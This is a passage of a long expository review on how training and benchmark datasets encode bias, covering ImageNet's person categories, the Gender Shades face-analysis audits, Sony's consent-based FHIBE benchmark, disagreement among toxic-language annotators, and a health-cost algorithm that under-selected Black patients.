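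Yang and colleagues decided not to release these labels, since a wrong guess about someone's gender or skin colour could distress the person in the photograph. They proposed a website that would balance a category on request by leaving out images of the larger group. To stop users from working out the hidden labels, it would also discard a tenth of the smaller group's images. A category with 80 pictures of men and 20 of women would shrink to 36 pictures, 18 of each. Without the labels, however, outside researchers cannot use these images to measure a model's fairness gaps.

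### An audit and a withdrawal

Yang and colleagues' filtering did not change the popular 1,000-category subset, because its three person categories passed both tests. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, audited this subset and found 62 images that were pornographic, exposed people's private parts, or were voyeuristic photographs of women taken on beaches or up their skirts. These images were in ordinary clothing categories, such as "bikini" and "miniskirt", so reviewing the category names would not have caught them. Using a commercial face search engine, Prabhu and Birhane could easily identify women in such pictures, including teachers and professors.

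Prabhu and Birhane also used face-analysis software, which counted about 74,000 men and 27,000 women. These figures are rough. Prabhu and Birhane themselves call guessing gender from appearance scientifically flawed, and Yang and colleagues had avoided face detectors because they feared the detectors would miss some groups more than others. The software detected people in about 83,000 images, but when the ImageNet team later had humans check the output of a different detector, they found faces in roughly 240,000 images, or 17% of the subset.

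Prabhu and Birhane then examined 80 Million Tiny Images, which nobody had audited before. This collection also took its labels from WordNet, and the common benchmarks CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 derive from it. Some of its photographs of people were labeled with racist and sexist slurs. Prabhu and Birhane recommended removing the offensive categories, as the ImageNet team had planned to do. After the press reported on a draft of their paper, the dataset's makers withdrew the entire collection.

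Withdrawing a dataset stops new downloads from the official site, but existing copies and models trained on it remain. Crawford and Paglen had warned about this when other image collections disappeared in 2019. Outsiders also lose a way to trace a model's faults back to the dataset. Prabhu and Birhane likewise want large datasets open to inspection, and propose that makers publish an "audit card" of measured contents and known faults, similar to a datasheet. They found that Tencent's public image dataset still contained at least 315 of the categories that the ImageNet team had rejected. Nobody outside Google could run such a check on the company's private collection of 300 million images.

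### Repair or abolition

The two sides of the dispute agree more than they seem to. The ImageNet team discarded 94% of the person categories, accepting that most of them should not exist, at least in an image dataset. They also cautioned that even an inoffensive label may be impossible or unethical to infer from a picture, and wondered whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball". Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removals in a 2019 statement to The Art Newspaper, but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues.

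They disagree over the 158 categories that survived. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) examined these categories and objected to labels such as "stranger", which describes a relationship rather than a person. They found that the category "model" consisted almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, and that "sleeper" included people photographed without their knowledge on trains and in bed. They call the underlying mistake "automated essentialism", the belief that software can read a person's identity from their appearance. Crawford is a party to the dispute, so this is not an independent assessment, but the examples are easy to check. The argument is convincing for character, family ties and beliefs, but less so for "trumpeter", because a photograph can show someone playing a trumpet, even if it can't show whether they do so for a living.

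Demographic labels are the hardest case because measuring bias can require them. Yang and colleagues had to pay workers to classify strangers by appearance to find that dark-skinned people were scarce, and "Excavating AI" condemns this practice. A ban on such labels would have prevented the count. An alternative is to ask people to describe themselves, as in Casual Conversations, a dataset cited by Luccioni and Crawford whose paid volunteers gave their own age and gender. This method doesn't work for millions of photographs collected from the web without asking the people in them.

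Lyons goes further than either side in arguing that even perfect categories would not make surveillance fair, because surveillance always gives the watcher power over the watched. If he is right, some harms from face recognition do not come from the dataset.

### Effects on models

In 2021 the ImageNet team released a new version without the 2,674 rejected categories and the roughly one million images in them. However, Luccioni and Crawford found that 25,593 images from dropped categories were still in the dataset under other labels. For example, some pictures once labelled "cover girl" now appear under "G-string".

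Few developers switched to the new version. Luccioni and Crawford surveyed 65 publicly available models trained on the full ImageNet, 20 of them made after the new version came out. Only one model had used the new version, while 62 had used the 2011 version or a company's own variant of it, although the official site no longer offered the original. The survey could not cover commercial systems, whose makers rarely reveal their training data.

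A model trained on the new version cannot label anyone a kleptomaniac, because the new version has no such label, but it may not treat people more fairly in other tasks. Developers often take a model trained on ImageNet, replace its categories with their own and keep the visual patterns it has learned. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* argues that biases carry over in this way, even into uses such as predictive policing. To test this, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on the old version and one on the new, adapt both to the same task and compare their fairness gaps. Yang and colleagues, Prabhu and Birhane, and Luccioni and Crawford did not run that experiment.

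When the ImageNet team blurred the faces in the 1,000-category subset, models became only slightly less accurate at recognising objects. Another group cut the full collection to about half its categories by dropping those with the fewest images, and models trained on the rest did as well as before or better. Removing the person categories may therefore have little effect on accuracy, but neither result shows whether it would narrow any gap between groups.

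## Face datasets from Gender Shades to FHIBE

ImageNet's critics showed only what was in the dataset. Research on face analysis software has better evidence of how datasets affect the products people use. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. The worst of them misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Timnit Gebru was also the lead author of the datasheet proposal, whose first draft appeared about a month later.

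### Who was in the benchmarks

Makers of face datasets often run face detection software over a large set of photographs and keep the faces it finds. Any kind of face the software tends to miss will be scarce in the dataset. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs, was the gold standard for face recognition. By one estimate, it was 77.5% male and 83.5% White. The developers of one recognition system reported 97.35% accuracy on it without breaking the figure down by race or gender.

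Buolamwini and Gebru examined two newer benchmarks. IJB-A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2015, was meant to be geographically diverse, and its makers had avoided face detectors. Adience, from 2014, was for testing software that guesses gender and age. One of them gave each person a skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk. They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. By this measure, 79.6% of the people in IJB-A and 86.2% of those in Adience had lighter skin.

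Gender Shades classified faces by skin type rather than race because people who identify as Black in the US have many different skin tones, and because racial categories vary between countries. Skin tone also affects the photographs, since default camera settings suit lighter skin. However, the Fitzpatrick scale it used is skewed towards lighter skin. Three of the six types can apply to people perceived as White, which makes the scale coarse for everyone else.

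For a more balanced test, Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin and Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin, all countries where women hold many of the seats. Governments post these portraits online under permissive licences. A dermatologist decided the final skin types, and the researchers inferred gender from names, titles and appearance.

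They then ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company.

| Group | Share of IJB-A | Share of Adience | Share of Pilot Parliaments | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
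| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The error rates in the table are best read as the share of each group that the software misclassified, because the paper's figures add up only under that definition. The paper formally defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of faces classified as female that are really male.

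A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy, between 87.9% and 93.7%, might have thought the services suitable for everyone. A benchmark with the usual mix of people, such as IJB-A's, would have made them look even better, because darker-skinned women make up only 4.4% of it. If each group's error rate stayed the same, IBM's overall error rate would drop from 12.1% to about 5.1% with that mix, and Microsoft's from 6.3% to about 2.2%.

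Reporting each group separately would not have solved the problem on the older benchmark, because IJB-A has only 22 darker-skinned women. An error rate of 35% among them would have a margin of error of about 20 points, compared with about 6 points among the 271 in Pilot Parliaments. None of the three companies reported results on any existing gender benchmark in its documentation.

Picture quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which were of comparable resolution and showed the widest range of skin types. Among these, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else, though the set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women for comparison. Buolamwini and Gebru also do not attribute the gap to skin colour alone.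 Darker skin may be associated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were scarce in the companies' training data, which none of them described.

If software should not infer gender from faces, as Crawford and Paglen argue, then equal error rates are a poor goal. Buolamwini and Gebru call the two-category view of gender reductionist and say they used it because the products they tested did.

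### Testing the companies again

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before publishing them with the companies' names. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. By then all three had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190.

The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates had narrowed from 34.4 percentage points to 16.7 at IBM, from 20.8 to 1.5 at Microsoft, and from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++. Error rates were still highest for darker-skinned women, but they had also fallen the most for this group, by 17.7 to 30.4 points. They did not rise for any other group, and overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

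Buolamwini and Raji also tested services from two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the service from Kairos, a small face recognition company, misclassified 22.5%. Neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. These results look much like those of the named companies a year earlier.

Publicity may have made the difference. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, and the biggest gains were for the group it had singled out, which ordinary product development would not necessarily produce. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. Buolamwini and Raji also didn't choose them at random. They added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit.

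IBM, Microsoft and Kairos publicly suggested that more diverse data was important, but they did not reveal exactly what data they had added or whether they had also changed their training methods. The audit therefore can't establish whether balanced training data removes the gap, which would require a controlled experiment.

Some of the measured improvement may also be specific to this test. The companies didn't have the benchmark, but the paper gave enough detail for them to build their own version. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Buolamwini and Raji measured 17.0%. IBM counted only classifications with a confidence score above 99%. Buolamwini and Raji counted every classification but left out photographs in which the software found no face, so failures to detect a face did not count as errors.

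Police use face software to recognise people, and software that gets better at guessing gender doesn't necessarily get better at that. NIST later tested 189 algorithms on face verification, or deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches, which can make an innocent person a suspect, were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

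After protests for racial equality in June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to police, at least for a time. Critics of face recognition had cited *Gender Shades* in letters to companies and regulators, so it probably contributed to these decisions as well as to the lower error rates.

### The price of more faces

The obvious remedy for a dataset with too few dark-skinned people is to collect more photographs of them. After the audit, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces to address such shortages. It took the photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, where users had uploaded them under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. The users could not have known that reuse would include face recognition research, and many of the people in the photographs had never agreed to any licence.

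Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, call reliance on Creative Commons licences a loophole. These licences lift copyright restrictions on a photograph, but privacy law protects the face in it. Illinois's biometric privacy law, for example, requires the consent of the person shown even if the image is public. Andrews and colleagues argue that European and Chinese law also require consent for using faces in this way.

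Letting people opt out afterwards doesn't help much. People can ask to be removed from FFHQ, a widely used face dataset collected without consent, but those who never agreed to be in a dataset have little reason to check whether they are. Blurring bystanders' faces doesn't fully protect them either, because software trained on images of whole bodies can still re-identify some of them, and the detectors that find people to blur may work less well on darker skin.

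Consent can also be inadequate. Andrews and colleagues mention an attempt to correct racial bias by recruiting homeless people of colour, who may have felt unable to refuse the money. In another project, researchers obtained informed consent but used the photographs to train a model to distinguish Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces. Critics objected that the model could assist the surveillance of Uyghurs in China, most of whom had no say in the project.

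Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found in 2021 that withdrawn face datasets stayed in use through copies and derivatives. A derivative can carry over a consent problem even when its makers are trying to be careful. In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) wanted to avoid sorting people into races and genders, so they asked annotators which of three faces looked least like the other two. They paid the 1,645 annotators $15 an hour and got their consent. But they took the 4,921 faces from FFHQ, and to select a varied set they used guesses about ethnicity, gender and age made by other people and a model.

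### A benchmark built on consent

Andrews and Xiang also helped make the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI released in November 2025 alongside a paper in Nature. It was meant to let developers check for bias without using photographs taken from the web. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, report that it contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people. The images come from 81 countries and territories, according to Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?*.

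To build FHIBE, Sony hired four data companies to recruit people, who submitted photographs of themselves, usually about six each. They were warned that strangers might misuse the pictures, for instance to make deepfakes, and then signed a consent form covering publication of their faces and bodies. Sony required the data companies to pay at least the local minimum wage. Workers removed bystanders, number plates and other identifying details by painting over them with plausible background. The team chose this over blurring because it hides more and keeps the scene natural, as Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) explains.

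FHIBE participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony then replaces their images, issues a new version and emails everyone who downloaded the old one to tell them to delete it. Sony can do this because it records who downloads FHIBE, a step that makers of earlier face datasets often skipped or could not enforce once copies spread. Deletion still depends on users obeying the email, and Sony doesn't track what they do with the files. Withdrawal also has no effect on software already developed with the images.

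The people in the photographs reported their own age, ancestry, pronouns and skin tone, so nobody had to guess them. Alice Xiang, who led the project, told AIhub in *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that the team asked for pronouns rather than gender identity or sex because people more often share their pronouns publicly. The datasheet is unusually thorough, but it leaves unclear what the team collected, because one passage lists gender identity and biological sex among the things participants reported and another lists only pronouns.

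Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or $30 per image. Legal work, quality checks and a data platform added about $450,000, for a total of roughly $74 per image, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Sony could afford this for a benchmark, but a million training images at $30 each would cost $30 million. Xiang hopes researchers will find ways to train good models on smaller datasets, which would make paying for consent more practical.

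Sony aimed for equal numbers of people in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but didn't achieve this. Young people and people of African and Asian ancestry are overrepresented, while older people and those with lighter skin are underrepresented. The groups also average only about 40 people each, so gaps measured between them will be noisy.

The participants are also less varied than the number of countries suggests. They had to pass a short English test and use a digital camera or phone released in 2011 or later. Residents of mainland China could not take part, and neither could residents of California, Illinois, Texas or Washington, probably because of privacy laws like the one in Illinois. Consent-based collection can therefore leave out the people the law protects most.

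### What FHIBE revealed, and what it may test

Sony's researchers used FHIBE to test software that detects faces, compares them and estimates people's poses. Their post on Springer Nature's website, *FHIBE*, reports that models tended to work better for younger people and people with lighter skin, though results varied by model and task. They also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and BLIP-2, which answers questions about images. CLIP misgendered people because of their hairstyles. BLIP-2 disproportionately linked people of African ancestry with rural settings, and some of its answers associated them with crime.

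The older benchmarks could not easily have exposed these biases, because they lack details such as hairstyle and background. The results may not hold for newer models, since CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023. Nature Asia reports that FHIBE's makers compared it with 27 existing datasets and judged that it set a higher standard for diversity and consent. This is their own assessment, but consent and self-reported labels are clear improvements on Diversity in Faces.

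Xiang said in the AIhub interview that several teams at Sony had used FHIBE to check their models, and that outside institutions had downloaded it many times. She did not describe a model that became fairer as a result. *Gender Shades* named products on sale and later tested them again, which gave their makers a reason to act, whereas a company that tests its own models with FHIBE can keep the results to itself.

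FHIBE's terms of use allow training on the dataset only for tools that detect or reduce bias. They also forbid predicting people's gender or race from the images, and testing software that sorts people by biometric traits. On a plain reading, this rules out repeating *Gender Shades* with FHIBE, since that audit tested such software. The terms also forbid using FHIBE to test tools for law enforcement, where a false match can lead to an arrest. These restrictions prevent anyone from using the images to improve products that Sony's participants might object to, but they also prevent auditors from using the images to expose bias in those products.

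More recent research examines whether a model should judge a face at all. *FairLens* (Khazaie, 2026) tests models that interpret images and text by asking them questions about hiring, law and healthcare, using real photographs of people of different ages, races and genders. Many of the questions, such as whether someone is qualified for a job, cannot be answered from the photograph, so the model should decline. The weakest model answered 99% of these questions anyway. A model that did this equally often for every group would have no fairness gap on that measure, but Crawford and Paglen's objection would still apply. The *FairLens* questions work with any face dataset that has demographic labels, so FHIBE, with its self-reported labels, would suit them well if Sony's restrictions on testing high-risk uses allow it.

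## Who labels toxic language

The people in FHIBE's photographs could report their own age and ancestry. Whether a comment is toxic, meaning hateful, abusive or otherwise offensive, depends partly on who reads it, so there is no known answer to check a label against. Website operators want software that finds toxic comments, and developers train it on comments that paid annotators have labelled. Mistakes in those labels can get harmless posts taken down. They can also affect other models, since developers use similar software to filter the scraped web text that those models are trained on.

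### From instruction to majority vote

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train software that detects toxic language. The makers of the smaller one found tweets using 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. At least three online workers then sorted each of the roughly 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the most common answer became the label. For the larger collection, five workers judged each of about 100,000 tweets, using slightly different categories, including "abusive".

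The makers of a dataset influence its labels when they choose which tweets to collect. The search terms probably help explain why 77% of the tweets in the smaller collection are labeled "offensive". In a third popular collection, one user wrote 99% of the racist tweets, so a model trained on it may learn to recognize that person's style rather than racism.

The final majority vote hides disagreement among the annotators. Suppose 90% of group Y but only 20% of group X would find a comment toxic, perhaps because it mocks group Y. Five annotators vote, four from X and one from Y. A majority will label the comment toxic if at least three X annotators find it toxic (about 3%), or if exactly two do (15%) and the Y annotator agrees (90%), which has a combined probability of about 14%. The total chance of a toxic label is therefore about 17%.

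| Annotators | Expected share who say "toxic" | Chance that the majority says "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 from X, 1 from Y | 34% | 17% |
| 3 from X, 2 from Y | 48% | 41% |
| 2 from X, 3 from Y | 62% | 82% |

Replacing two of the five annotators reverses the likely label, even though nobody has changed their mind or made a mistake. Hiring more annotators in the same proportions would not help. With 80 from group X and 20 from group Y, about 34 would call the comment toxic, and a majority almost never would. The label would look more reliable but would still reflect only the view of group X.

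### Tweets in African American English

African American English is a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with software that looks for typical words. In both collections, tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to carry a toxic label. The correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 for "abusive" in the larger one. The search terms may have picked out harsher tweets in one dialect than in another, so these correlations don't prove that the annotators were biased. Sap and colleagues assume that no dialect is more toxic on average, and concede that checking this would take a deep understanding of social norms.

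They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not considered offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in the English that the software associated with white users. The second classifier wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. These gaps are in addition to any bias in the labels.

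The first classifier's overall accuracy was nevertheless higher for tweets in African American English (94.3%) than for the others (87.5%). With so many false alarms, it could be that accurate only if about 88% or more of the test tweets in African American English were labeled "offensive", which meant it could score well by flagging nearly all tweets in the dialect.

The bias also carried over to new tweets. On a separate collection, the first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for the others. For tweets by users who had reported their race, the averages were 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found systematic racial bias in all five Twitter datasets they tested. Davidson and Weber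 had helped make the smaller of the two collections that Sap and colleagues studied.

To test whether more context would change annotators' judgments, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets, five workers per tweet. One group saw only the text, another also saw the estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

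| Question | Text only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first column are statistically significant except the one for dialect in the second row. However, the workers who saw a dialect or race also read that certain words are usually harmless when Black speakers use them, which was a strong hint about how to answer. Some may simply have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so their study does not show how much the gap in false alarms would have shrunk.

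### Annotators' beliefs

About three quarters of the workers in that experiment were white, but *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) gives reason to doubt that hiring more Black annotators would be enough to fix the problem. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answered questionnaires measuring their beliefs on subjects such as free speech, traditional values and racial resentment. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swear words.

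People who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs found the hostile posts less racist. The correlation was -0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. Black raters found these posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5).

The results for African American English were much weaker. People with more racist beliefs were more likely to call these posts racist, but the correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. Only about 83 of the raters were Black, so a small difference could have gone undetected. In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 raters, conservatives rated posts in African American English as both more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

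Sap and colleagues also compared annotators' ratings with the scores of Perspective, a widely used commercial toxicity detector from a Google sister company. According to the 2019 study, Perspective scores "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" as 6%. On the hostile posts, its scores correlated more closely with the ratings of people who held strong racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of people who did not (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot. They recommend that dataset makers report annotators' attitudes as well as demographics, for example in a datasheet.

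### Keeping every answer

If annotators disagree for reasons like these, a dataset can keep their individual answers instead of merging them. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) does this for chatbot safety. It contains 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful, split into sets of 990 and 350. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, but 123 Americans each judged every conversation in the smaller set. The published file gives every answer along with the rater's gender, age group and race or ethnicity, so anyone can recalculate the labels for a different mix of people or with a rule other than majority vote.

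The raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's verdict was "unsafe". A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the result. The expert label differed from the raters' majority verdict in 34% of conversations. In 4% the expert said "safe" and the majority said "unsafe". In the other 30%, about 105 conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", so a developer relying on the majority would have either missed a danger or avoided an overcautious label. Aroyo and colleagues don't declare either side correct, and suggest that experts and raters should work out the standard together.

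Someone still has to decide which answers count. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. By their figures, 14 of the 19 were men, although the original pool had almost equal numbers of men and women. Removing careless raters is reasonable, but a rater who sincerely finds nothing unsafe looks much like one who clicks without reading. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating honest disagreement from error needs more work.

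DICES also doesn't record raters' beliefs, which predicted ratings better than race did in *Annotators with Attitudes*. It still records more about raters' demographics than most datasets do. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) uses DICES to show how annotators' demographics can be documented in a format software can read.

### Bias or power

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) argue in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* that research on annotators' biases focuses on the wrong people. They write that much of it assumes that a true label exists and that workers spoil the data by following their own judgement. They doubt that workers have that much freedom, because clients choose the categories, managers pass on the instructions, and workers who ignore the instructions may be banned from the platform.

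Few of these workers can risk telling a client that a category makes no sense, because they depend on the job. One annotator whom Miceli and colleagues interviewed, a retired Venezuelan woman, had a monthly pension worth one US dollar. Others, in Argentina, earned about $1.80 an hour. When workers don't object, the client's assumptions go into the dataset unchallenged.

Miceli and colleagues want researchers to "study up", the anthropologist Laura Nader's term for studying people with power. They would ask who orders the labels, what those clients want and how their demands affect the workers. One of their examples is Facebook's rule that users must give their real names. In 2015 the company's software failed to recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans, and Facebook cancelled their accounts. More Indigenous names in the training data might have prevented these errors,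 but Facebook would still have decided what counts as a real name.

The main reply to this critique is that annotators' differences are measurable and change the labels. The correlation of -0.57 in *Annotators with Attitudes* is hard to reconcile with the idea that personal views hardly matter, though Sap and colleagues did not write the paper as an answer to Miceli. They also point out that annotators for many toxic language datasets received detailed definitions, yet some of these datasets are biased against African American English. This point is weaker, because the definitions themselves may have contributed to the bias.

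Sap and colleagues asked people for their own opinion, which gave beliefs as much influence as possible, while the workers in Miceli's research had to meet a client's specification. The 2019 experiment on dialect suggests that instructions matter too. New information and guidance cut the share of "yes" answers by about a fifth to a third, and the people who design a task decide whether annotators get them. Researchers could find out which influence is larger by giving several sets of instructions to annotators with different beliefs and varying the pay and penalties. Miceli and colleagues rely on interviews and argument and did not run such a test, so their claim that conditions matter more than private bias is plausible but unproven.

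Their approach is closer to that of DICES than the dispute suggests. Citing earlier work by Aroyo, they propose treating a worker's disagreement as a possible sign of a fault in the data.

### Documentation with data workers

Miceli and colleagues also think that documentation should describe how people produced a dataset as well as what it contains. A datasheet separates a dataset's creators from its consumers, but a company that orders labels to its own specification is both. For *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli, Yang and colleagues spent two and a half years with two labelling companies, which they call Alamo and Action Data. Alamo is in Buenos Aires and recruits from poor neighbourhoods. Action Data is in Bulgaria, and by 2021 it sent most of its work to annotators in Syria.

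At first, Alamo mostly kept records that measured workers, including a scoreboard of individual performance that the whole company could see. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), based on fieldwork at two data centres, also describes annotation as work defined by monitoring and counting. Alamo later built a wiki describing each project, but many annotators could not read all of it because clients demanded secrecy. Action Data drafted its forms for managers and clients in English, which most of the Syrian annotators could not read.

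In one workshop, Action Data's clients had to imagine what annotators would want to know. They wrote cards about categories, borderline cases and the precision required. The annotators then pointed out that the clients had missed how much the job paid and whether the data could harm the people in it or distress the people labelling it. Precision and pay were connected, because more exact outlines take longer to draw but Action Data's workers were not paid more for them.

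The resulting proposal lists questions that annotators want answered, including who the client is, where the data come from, what the finished model will do, how difficult the task is and what each worker earns. Documentation should also include a dated log of changes to the instructions and a review at the end of each project, in which workers can report problems to the client. An outsider who finds a strange label could use the log to check whether the client had asked for it. The datasheet includes some of the same questions, but it is usually written after the dataset is finished, when the answers can no longer help the annotators.

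The proposal has been discussed in workshops but not tested for its effect on labels. The projects discussed there involved fake identity cards and harbour footage, so it is uncertain how well the questions suit toxic language. Documentation also took time, and at Alamo much of the burden fell on the workers it was meant to help. Alamo's managers turned down a workshop session without managers present, which may have kept some complaints out of the findings.

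Data workers have since taken a larger part in this research. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a workers' union helped map the companies involved and write a questionnaire for its members. Miceli, in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, describes a project in which the workers are the researchers.

### Language models as annotators

Many developers now have language models assign labels, which is faster and much cheaper than paying people. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini labelled 7,838 texts that people had already checked for hate speech, and it agreed with them on 86.4%. It called 748 texts hateful that people had not, and missed 270 that people had. But a high agreement rate can hide the same problem as a majority vote, because the human labels may reflect only one group's view.

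Agreement can be far lower when the judgement is subtler. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compares human ratings of replies to hate speech with ratings by OLMo 2, an openly available model. Agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.14, depending on which quality of the reply was rated, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It also varied with the group the hate speech targeted, but was not consistently lower for any one group. The model seems to have been a poor judge in general, rather than biased against one group.

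*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares models' labels with those of annotators grouped by age, gender and region. When the researchers built a model's profile from any of three datasets, its labels were least like those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most like those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. With a fourth dataset, which had supplied the annotators, the closest groups differed from model to model. A model's resemblance to a group depends partly on the texts used to measure it, so a developer can't assume that a published result applies to new data.

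Datasets that keep individual answers make such comparisons possible. *SimBench* (2025), for example, uses the larger part of DICES, which averages 72 answers per question, to test how well models simulate human judgements.

Most of what a data statement records about annotators, such as their age and native language, has no equivalent for a model. Under a checklist reproduced in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025), researchers therefore report the background of human annotators or the characteristics of any model that labelled the data. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends publishing the prompts, the label definitions and the code that combines several answers into one. Because companies update their models, it also recommends running the same test examples before and after each update and reporting any change.

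Language models may need more detailed annotation instructions than people do. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) points out that human annotators learn a good deal from feedback during training that written guidelines often leave out. A model needs those details in its prompt, which may therefore record the client's wishes more fully than the guidelines for human workers did.

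Even with the complete prompt, readers cannot tell whose views the labels match. To document that, a dataset's makers would have to ask several groups of people to label a sample of the data and report the model's agreement with each group. This would still require human annotators, and the documentation should also cover their instructions and pay.

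## Court, census, credit and health records used as labels

Developers can take labels from existing records, such as hospital bills, arrest files and loan histories, instead of using annotators. These records are cheap and cover far more people than annotators could, but they may not measure what the developer wants to predict. A hospital bill, for example, measures how much treatment a patient received, and some very ill people receive little.

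### Health care costs and illness

US hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

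The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so checking the scores only against actual costs would have shown almost no bias. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

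Obermeyer and colleagues also had diagnoses and test results. At the score where selection became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and blood sugar at the same score, so the gap was not just due to how doctors record diagnoses.

The cause was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work. Discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system may also contribute. In one trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor. The types of spending fit this explanation, since Black patients had lower costs for specialists and higher costs for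 emergency visits and dialysis. A comparison of average bills would have hidden the gap, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540).

To estimate how many people the algorithm had passed over, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could be expected to achieve this, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm had to predict.

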